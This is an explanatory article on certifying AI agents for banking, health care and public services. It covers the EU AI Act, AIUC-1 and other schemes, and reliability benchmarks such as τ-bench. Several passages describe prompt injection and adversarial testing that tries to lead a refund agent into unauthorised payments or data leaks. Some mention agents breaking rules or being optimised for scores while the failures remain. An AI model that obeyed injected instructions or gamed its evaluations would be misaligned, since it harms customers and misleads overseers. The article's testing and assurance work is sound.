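# Certifying AI agents for finance, medicine and public services: testing, documentation and the capacity to audit

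## What does it mean to certify an AI agent?

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a defined system meets a defined standard. Lifts, pacemakers and payment terminals are certified before they go on sale. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, with limited supervision, by calling tools such as databases or payment systems. In finance, medicine and public administration, the law already requires proof of competence for people and products, but there is no settled way for an outside body to certify an agent that works in these fields.

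The word "agent" has no agreed meaning, which is part of the difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed how researchers define and measure agents and found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that calls a tool, a program that pursues a long objective unaided and a program that adapts over time can all be called agents, but each needs different tests. A reader therefore learns very little from the word "agent" on a certificate, so the certifier has to describe the particular system.

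### A system under stated conditions

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle card refunds. A customer writes in the bank's app that a shop charged her twice. The agent looks up her transactions, checks the case against the bank's refund policy and may ask her a question. It then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. The bank limits each refund to €200, and the agent can pay only to the card that the shop charged.

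The AI model only produces text, including requests to call a tool. The rest comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The bank can therefore change the agent's risks without changing the model. If it raises the limit to €5,000, a wrong payment can cost twenty-five times as much. If it adds a tool for changing card details, someone who fools the agent can redirect money as well as obtain it. If it opens the agent to business customers, whose contracts follow other refund rules, every earlier test result concerns the wrong policy for them. A certifier who had examined only the model would have no reason to notice these changes. Certification needs to cover the model, scaffold, tools and permissions together, under stated operating conditions, meaning the tasks, users and environment for which the certificate is valid.

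European law already points this way. The EU AI Act, reproduced in its current form in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's "intended purpose" to include the specific context and conditions of use. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, assessors consider complex and agentic systems as a whole. A bank that split the refund job among three cooperating agents would presumably still have one system to assess.

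A certificate for the refund agent might then read:

> Version 3.2 of the refund agent meets standard X when it handles requests in English from the bank's retail card customers, using the model, scaffold and tools listed in the annex and a limit of €200 per refund. In our tests, it paid refunds forbidden by the bank's policy at a rate below the standard's maximum, and it referred every case above its limit to an employee.

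Both sentences are narrow. They don't cover the same model at another bank, version 3.3, or whether the bank's refund policy treats customers fairly.

### Who assesses, and what they issue

The vendor that built the agent can test it, which is self-assessment. The bank can test it before buying, which is customer assessment. Or a third-party evaluator can do so, meaning a body that neither built nor deploys the agent and examines it for others to rely on. The vendor has the fullest access and the strongest reason to find a pass. The bank knows its own customers and policy, but it tests for its own purposes and other people have little ground to rely on the result. (If the bank built the agent itself, the vendor and the customer are the same company and only an outsider adds independence.)

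Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe the same trade-off between internal assessors, who face conflicts of interest, and outside assessors, who may lack critical data. They define third parties as everyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which can include a bank's own internal audit department. A certificate meant for customers and supervisors needs a stricter definition, in which the evaluator belongs to neither the vendor nor the bank.

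The terms for this work overlap, and people in the field use them inconsistently. Evaluation is measurement, such as running the refund agent through several hundred cases and counting the errors. An auditor compares findings with criteria set beforehand and reports where the system falls short. In attestation, somebody puts their name to a statement that the system meets the requirements. A vendor can attest to its own product, while attestation by a third party is called certification. Accreditation is a higher body's formal statement that a certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain it comes from the national accreditation service, UKAS. Conformity assessment is the general name for testing, inspection, audit and certification against stated requirements. Assurance is broader and covers all the work of giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim about a system.

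Kim and colleagues distinguish audit from assurance more sharply than most. In their usage, an audit concerns a system's outcomes and usually happens after deployment, while assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. An auditor of the refund agent would count wrong refunds, and an assurance professional would also ask who chose the €200 limit, who reads the cases the agent hands over and what happens after a complaint. The wider scope seems right to me in principle for an agent, since much of its safety depends on the arrangements around it.

 

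There is less evidence that good process causes good outcomes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show this and instead rely on it as a widely accepted premise. The gap matters because some certificates, including those under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, cover how an organisation manages AI, not how any one agent behaves.

### From standard to regulator

Before the vendor of the refund agent can get a certificate, somebody must write a standard with requirements precise enough that an agent can fail them, such as a maximum rate of forbidden refunds and a method for measuring it. A laboratory or the certifier tests the agent against that standard. The certifier, which an accreditation body has already checked, then reviews the results and issues the certificate if the agent passes. The regulator can then accept the certificate as evidence, ask for more, or act against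 the bank despite the certificate.

Several of these links are weak or missing. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK technology ministry found that technical standards were still developing, so it was unclear what requirements AI systems and their assessors should meet. Certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The ministry judged the market too immature for accreditation of assurance firms to deliver its full benefits, and it left the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope.

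A voluntary certificate has only the legal force that a contract, a court or a supervisor gives it. EU product law can give firmer legal weight to following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. If the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal and a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption shifts the burden of argument, but an authority can still rebut it.

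A certificate also does not make every use of the system lawful. The AI Act leaves consumer protection law in place, so a bank whose certified agent wrongly refuses a refund still owes it to the customer. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

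### The EU AI Act's high-risk regime

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that requires a third-party assessment under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Medical devices are the main example in health care. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

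Point 5 of that list, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers most of the relevant uses in finance and public services. It includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except when the system is used to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care. Emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients are covered too.

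Having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt an agent under these headings from the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives draft examples, two of which concern chatbots for officials who decide benefit applications. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, falls within the category but is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, provided that the official reviews the information.

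Some of the results look odd. Software that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefit is high-risk, while fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. Pricing a health insurance policy is high-risk, but checking a claim under that policy is not, even though the Commission concedes that the outcome might affect a person's enjoyment of the insurance.

| Use | High-risk? | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
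|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit | Yes, Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life or health insurance | Yes, Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Managing health insurance claims | No, according to the draft examples | No assessment under this regime | – |
| Eligibility for public benefits or health care | Yes, Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
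| Emergency triage without clinical assessment or diagnosis | Yes, Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs third-party assessment under device law | Yes, Annex I | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Remote biometric identification | Yes, Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess conformity under an EU law. The Act rarely requires one in these fields, as the table shows. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of every Annex III system outside biometrics follow "internal control", a self-assessment with no notified body. An agent that recommends whether a family receives housing support can therefore enter service once its own provider has judged that it complies. The Commission may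 later require outside assessment for such uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies, already in short supply, have the capacity.

For medical devices, the manufacturer follows the procedure in device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the device procedure takes precedence if the device also performs a use listed in Annex III. The amendment also contains the codes that notified bodies use to declare what they are competent to assess. "Agentic AI" is listed under emerging technologies and must be combined with a code for a product law or for biometrics, but credit, insurance and benefits have no code.

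The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the product rules, which cover systems under Annex I, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Article 113). The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an agent. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

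The refund agent probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex III does not mention refunds, and the nearest draft example, a system that handles complaints after a loan decision, is out of scope so long as it does not assess creditworthiness. But the agent's status depends on how the vendor describes and sells it. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The law firm William Fry adds that one high-risk function brings the whole system under the rules. If the bank sold its refund agent as a general banking assistant that could also judge loan applicants, the rules would cover the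 refund work too. If the agent is limited to refunds, it needs no certificate under the AI Act, and any certificate its vendor obtains, such as one under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is voluntary.

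## What do today's certificates for AI agents attest?

Most certificates that AI vendors show customers cover the vendor itself, such as how it secures its computers, who approves its decisions and how it manages AI in general. AIUC-1 covers a particular agent, and its assessment includes attacking that agent to see what it does. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, AIUC-1 was the only published standard designed for agents in mid-2026 that combined independent certification with such testing.

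The standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building the insurance, audit and certification that businesses need before they adopt agents. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

### Inside AIUC-1

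AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, reproduces the requirements and controls from that month's release. The release has 51 active requirements in six domains. The examples below apply them to the refund agent from the previous section.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
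|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It can read only the data that its task needs (A003) |
| Security | 10 | Outsiders test whether hostile messages can manipulate it (B001) |
| Safety | 12 | It does not stray into medical advice or politics (C004) |
| Reliability | 4 | It cannot make payments outside its authority (D003) |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model (E004) |
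| Society | 2 | Nobody can use it to plan a cyberattack (F001) |

AIUC's submission uses a refund agent as an example. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool, and the main requirement is D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls". The vendor must have safeguards that stop the agent's tool calls from "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope". For each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor should have and others that it may have. For D003, the controls it should have include checking each call before it runs, logging it, and "enforcing rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use". Human approval of sensitive operations is listed as a control it may have.

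The bank's limit of €200 per refund meets D003's requirement for a transaction cap. A limit of €5,000 would too, because D003 lets the vendor set the amount.

D004 also requires the vendor to appoint "expert third-parties to evaluate tool calls in AI systems" at least every three months. In AIUC's illustration, the testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. B001 covers attacks more broadly, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user or operator. Its controls call for "comprehensive adversarial testing at least quarterly", with an owner and a deadline for fixing what the testers find.

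None of these requirements has a pass mark. The July release sets no maximum for the share of attacks that succeed or the rate of wrong payments. C010, on harmful outputs, mentions a public benchmark, ToxiGen, but gives no required score. The only performance figure is in E004, which gives a 10% change in either direction on the vendor's own evaluations as an example of a change that needs approval.

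Leaving the number out is reasonable, since an error rate that is tolerable in an agent that books restaurant tables may be intolerable in one that pays out money. But the number then has to appear somewhere else, and in AIUC's illustration it appears in the assessment report. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retest, and the bank decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A customer who sees only the certificate therefore doesn't learn how often the agent failed or what failure rate the assessor was willing to accept.

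Some of the requirements are also optional, including several that a bank might take for granted: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), continued monitoring across risk categories (C008), and ways for users to pause or stop the system (C009). The hypothetical certificate in the previous section stated that the agent referred every case above its limit to an employee. An AIUC-1 certificate would not establish that unless the vendor had chosen the relevant options. In the society domain, the assessor relies mostly on test results from the developer of the underlying AI model.

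### From scoping to certificate

Assessment starts with scoping, which settles which agent the certificate will cover and which controls apply to it. A company with several agents usually begins with the riskiest, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), an account by the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. An agent that writes code faces requirements that a refund agent does not. The vendor has a good deal of freedom at this stage. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. (AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board, as a suggestion for the Board's own glossary.)

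Schellman describes four steps after scoping, which together take most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first gather the vendor's policies and technical documents and look for gaps. They then work with the vendor to close them. Next, AIUC tests the agent against attack scenarios, looking for prompt injection, false statements, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms, and AIUC reviews the assessment and issues the certificate.

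Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the tests include more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Mindgard explains that this figure counts scenarios across categories of attack, and that one technique can appear in many versions, for example in several languages, so the tests are less varied than the figure suggests. The bank needs to know how many of the scenarios involve an agent with payment tools and a refund policy, because even 5,000 attempts to make the agent swear would do little to test whether it pays the wrong people.

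An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published a procedure for an agent that fails one of these tests, so a customer cannot tell from public documents whether the certificate would lapse at once or the vendor would get time to fix the problem. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it added controls for voice agents, and that quarter it also merged two accountability requirements into others. Two certificates issued a year apart can therefore rest on different requirements, so a reader needs the version number as well as the date to know which requirements applied.

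The auditors judge the vendor's evidence, but AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself, so the auditors cover less than the phrase "independent audit" suggests. Schellman became the first auditor in February 2026, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page offers an "Operational Controls Audit", meaning a review of governance, policies, processes and controls.

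Companies that now hold the AIUC-1 certificate include ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, and Fieldguide, which sells agents that help accountants with audits. Schellman assessed Fieldguide (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). The most relevant holder for finance is BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations. BlackLine announced its certification on 18 November 2026 and described itself as the first agentic platform in its field to obtain one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

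BlackLine's customers must still connect such a product to their own accounts, set their own limits and decide which employees approve what. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate can inform a bank's checks on a supplier, but does not show that the bank has configured and controlled its own use properly. It also asked the Board not to treat certification as a guarantee of safety. Judging by the standard's text, this modest account of what an AIUC-1 certificate means is accurate.

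### Certificates for the company around the agent

Vendors often hold several certificates at once. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' policies, recorded in August that the coding-tool maker Cursor had added AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 to a list that previously contained only SOC 2. A customer could easily mistake these for three assessments of the same thing.

According to the training and certification body PECB, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and improving an AI management system. Such a system is a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures rather than software. The auditor asks whether the bank has a process for assessing the risks of its AI, whether somebody is responsible for it and whether staff follow it. The auditor can answer these questions without running the refund agent. The work overlaps with AIUC-1 on governance and data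 security, and Sensiba says companies already certified under ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their staff must know, how they demonstrate experience and when they may use outside experts. This gives an agent vendor's customers some reason to trust the certifier. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. AIUC-1 has no such outside accreditation, because AIUC accredits its own auditors.

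SOC 2 is older and comes from accountancy. An independent accountant examines a service company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality and writes a report with an opinion on them. Vendors advertise this report like a certificate, but it is technically an attestation report. The bank can learn from it whether a former employee of the vendor could still log in and change the refund agent's settings. As Zeltser notes, it does not cover the risks specific to agents, such as whether a customer could talk the agent into paying her twice.

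The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, runs a public registry called STAR, where cloud and AI companies publish evidence about their security. In October 2025 it launched STAR for AI, which it presented as a global framework with two levels (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Companies assess themselves at Level 1, and Level 2 adds outside assurance. That November, it announced that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Most of the underlying controls are organisational. For example, the auditor verifies that the company has audit policies for each cloud environment it uses under the first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*.

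Since June 2026, companies in the registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 trustmark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The registry makes it easier to find out who holds a certificate, but an entry may contain little about what was certified. For example, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) covers a company that sells AI sales coaching to insurers, financial firms and health care providers. The entry lists only the label "AIUC-1 v1.0", the date 21 July 2025 and a general description of the standard. It does not identify the agent, its tools or any test result. It also has no expiry date, so a hospital reading it more than a year later could not tell whether the certificate was still valid.

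| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Does the scheme test the agent? | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent system and the controls around it | Yes, at least every three months | The agent went through adversarial tests, and an auditor found the applicable controls in place. The failure rate remains unknown without the report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management system | No | The company has a working process for managing AI |
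| ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that certifies companies under 42001 | No | The certifier meets rules on competence and staffing |
| SOC 2 | The vendor's general controls, such as security | No | An accountant examined those controls and gave an opinion |
| STAR for AI | The vendor's AI security and governance | Not directly; assessors review controls | The vendor has declared that it has certain controls (Level 1) or has outside assurance of them (Level 2) |

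In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, launched an assurance certification that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines two of these schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). This makes practical sense because customers want to know about both the company and its agent, and accountants who write SOC 2 reports are bound by professional rules on independence that AI testers lack. But "comprehensive" seems too strong, because adding a report on general controls to AIUC-1 does not supply the missing error rate.

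### What NIST has produced so far

A public standard for agents would let certifiers test against criteria that no certification company owns. In the United States, this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose existing AI risk management framework is guidance that organisations cannot be certified against. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a programme for agents in February 2026. The programme has three parts, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity.

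By spring 2026 the programme had produced consultations, none of which sets a test that an agent could pass or fail. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for information on securing agents, with comments due on 9 March; listening sessions on obstacles to adopting AI, including in finance; and a concept paper on identity, open for comment until 2 April. NIST's older technical work is already in use, though. Its classification of attacks on AI systems is suggested in the controls under B001 as a basis for planning adversarial tests. Mindgard expects any NIST standard for agents to carry a lot of weight with American federal agencies, which would give AIUC-1 a serious competitor.

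### The case against AIUC-1, and the replies

AIUC-1 dates from 2025, so nobody has had time to find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones, which is the evidence that would matter most to a bank or an insurer. Zeltser thinks every new certification starts as a claim and earns credibility over several cycles, as buyers learn which questions to ask, so he does not treat the lack of evidence as a fatal objection.

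AIUC's supporters point to the standard's technical contributors, who come from institutions such as Stanford, MIT, MITRE and Google Cloud. Quarterly revisions also let the standard keep up with new attacks far better than an ISO standard could. These are good reasons to think that the requirements are sensible, but much weaker evidence that the certificate predicts how an agent will behave. Some of the apparent endorsements also overlap, since the Cloud Security Alliance both displays the trustmark in its registry and is a technical contributor to the standard.

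The more serious criticism is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors fill the gaps, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt, and the ratings were too high. He adds that vendors pick their own auditors, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient.

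Schellman responds that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, so it has nothing to gain from the advice a vendor receives. This addresses a real problem in auditing, but only for Schellman's part of the work. AIUC still does the gap-filling and the adversarial tests, so in effect it examines agents that it has helped to prepare. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and told the Financial Stability Board that banks should be free to use other frameworks. Its warning that relying on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence" applies equally to AIUC itself.

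AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, answer the comparison with rating agencies by pointing to the insurance. AIUC would lose money if agents it certified caused expensive accidents, so it has a reason to test them properly, whereas a rating agency lost little when a bond it had rated highly went bad. The founders present this link between certification and insurance as the point of the business. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, they argue that standards, audits and insurance together will give companies the confidence to adopt agents.

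The strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. AIUC is not a licensed insurer, according to press reports that Mindgard summarises. A partner issues the policy and bears the liability, while AIUC sets the price and earns commission, part of which may depend on how small the losses are. A year of heavy losses would therefore hurt AIUC, but less than it would hurt a company that paid the claims itself. Vendors also buy the insurance separately, after certification, and when a vendor has not bought it, AIUC risks only its reputation.

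Even for insured agents, the incentive works best for large losses. A data leak or a run of fraudulent payments would probably lead to a claim. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer €40, the customer is more likely to complain to the bank or give up, and an insurer may never learn how often such refusals happen.

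## What can current tests measure about an agent?

An AIUC-1 certificate does not include an error rate. To measure an error rate, a tester has to give the agent tasks with known correct outcomes and count how often it fails to reach them. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark. Current benchmarks can measure how often an agent succeeds, how consistently it behaves when the tester repeats or alters a task, and how often an attacker can misdirect it. But most published results are for general-purpose models in a researcher's scaffold, so the bank with the refund agent would have to rebuild the tests around its own tools and policy.

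### How a test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which researchers still use, illustrates the parts of an agent test. It simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy with rules such as allowing a customer to exchange an order only after delivery. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply the rest.

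A second language model plays the customer, using a description of who she is and what she wants that the agent never sees. In one task, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to learn all this by talking with her. Her wording varies between runs of the same task.

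When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one end state that the designers marked as correct. It also checks that the agent gave the customer the information she needed, in this task the two amounts. The agent must pass both checks, but it can do so through any sequence of steps.

This grading is fast and objective, but it is based mainly on the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. A refund agent that paid the right amount without checking who was asking would also pass.

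The bank could use the same design. It would connect the agent's tools to a copy of its transaction database, write instructions for simulated customers and have some of them ask for refunds that the policy forbids. If the agent made a forbidden payment, it would show up in the database at the end of the run.

Later benchmarks extend the same idea. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor τ²-bench adds a telecoms domain in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as in a real support call. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of service industries. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses 191 long tasks and also grades how efficiently an agent uses its tools.

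### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two customers with the same problem should get the same answer, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k runs. This differs from pass@k, common in tests of code-writing, which requires only one success in k runs. To estimate pass^k, the tester runs a task n times and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.8. The benchmark score is the average pass^k over all tasks.

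The chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task drops quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs succeeds in all eight of eight runs about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Each of a bank's customers still has a 90% chance of the right outcome, but the bank can't count on the agent to get every case right in a batch of identical ones.

Two refund agents could both average 90% over 100 tasks but have very different pass^8 scores. If the first handles 90 tasks correctly every time and always fails the other ten, its pass^8 is 90%. If the second succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. The bank could send the first agent's ten problem tasks to employees, but it couldn't do the same for the second, because any refund could go wrong.

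In the original 2024 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea beyond repeated success. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve scores. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

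| Dimension | Measure | How the tester obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeat each task and see whether the agent always succeeds or always fails |
| Consistency | Trajectory, kinds of action | Compare how often each kind of action occurs in different runs |
| Consistency | Trajectory, order of actions | Count the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Compare cost, time and tool calls across runs |
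| Robustness | Faults | Divide accuracy when tools fail by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Do the same with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | Do the same with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Count how often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
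| Predictability | Brier score | Subtract the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Count the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Subtract the average severity of the violations from 1 |

**Outcome consistency** is calculated as (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, then averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1 because its outcome is predictable. The estimate is rough when there are only a few runs. In five runs, the 90% agent has a 59% chance of succeeding every time and appearing perfectly consistent.

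**Fault robustness** is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. If the refund agent gets 80% of tasks right normally and 72% when the payment system keeps timing out, it scores 0.9.

To measure **calibration**, the tester groups the results by the agent's stated confidence. The score is 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − mean confidence|, where n is the number of results in a group and N is the total. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence on half its tasks and gets 70% of those right, then states 60% on the other half and gets 60% right. Its score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.9. A well-calibrated agent can still be unhelpful. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence on every one, nobody can tell which answers to check, so discrimination needs its own measure.

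**The safety score** is 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of the violations). A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. In a task with several violations, only the worst counts.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate hard constraint. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, and averaging safety with the other measures would hide this.

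Because the safety score is an average, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. A bank would much prefer the second agent, so a certifier needs the number of violations at each level of severity, which Rabanser and colleagues also report. The certifier also needs to check the levels themselves. Rabanser and colleagues' instructions to the language model that grades severity describe exposure of personal data as high, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but their formula gives that range only the medium weight of 0.5.

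### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them with data in a file. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

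Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also wrote five rewordings of each task, with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. They ran the tasks with a 20% chance of a fault at each tool call, and they also changed date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o, a language model, checked the full record for violations.

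Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This range is narrow partly because of how the measures are designed. The least accurate agent fails so regularly that its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of an agent that gets 62.2% of tasks right. A reliability score can therefore mislead readers who don't also see the agent's accuracy.

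Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Models' scores differed much more when instructions were reworded than when technical faults were introduced. Most of the recent, more capable models coped with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. Nearly all models scored close to 1 for handling faults, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, so a lasting fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

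Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.54 on discrimination, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. A bank therefore cannot rely on its agent to refer a refund to an employee whenever the agent is unsure, and needs fixed rules such as the €200 limit.

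Recent models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, the mistake the bank most needs to avoid.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is automatically consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. This holds for the models they tested. It is an open question whether the gap between accuracy and reliability persists in newer models, because the dashboard still stops at GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The dashboard does correct the formula for outcome consistency, which in the first version of the paper gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the older scores are not comparable with the current ones.

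The experiment has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold could produce a different profile. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers minimised randomness in the models' responses where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The choice of measures and weights is partly subjective, and a developer could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

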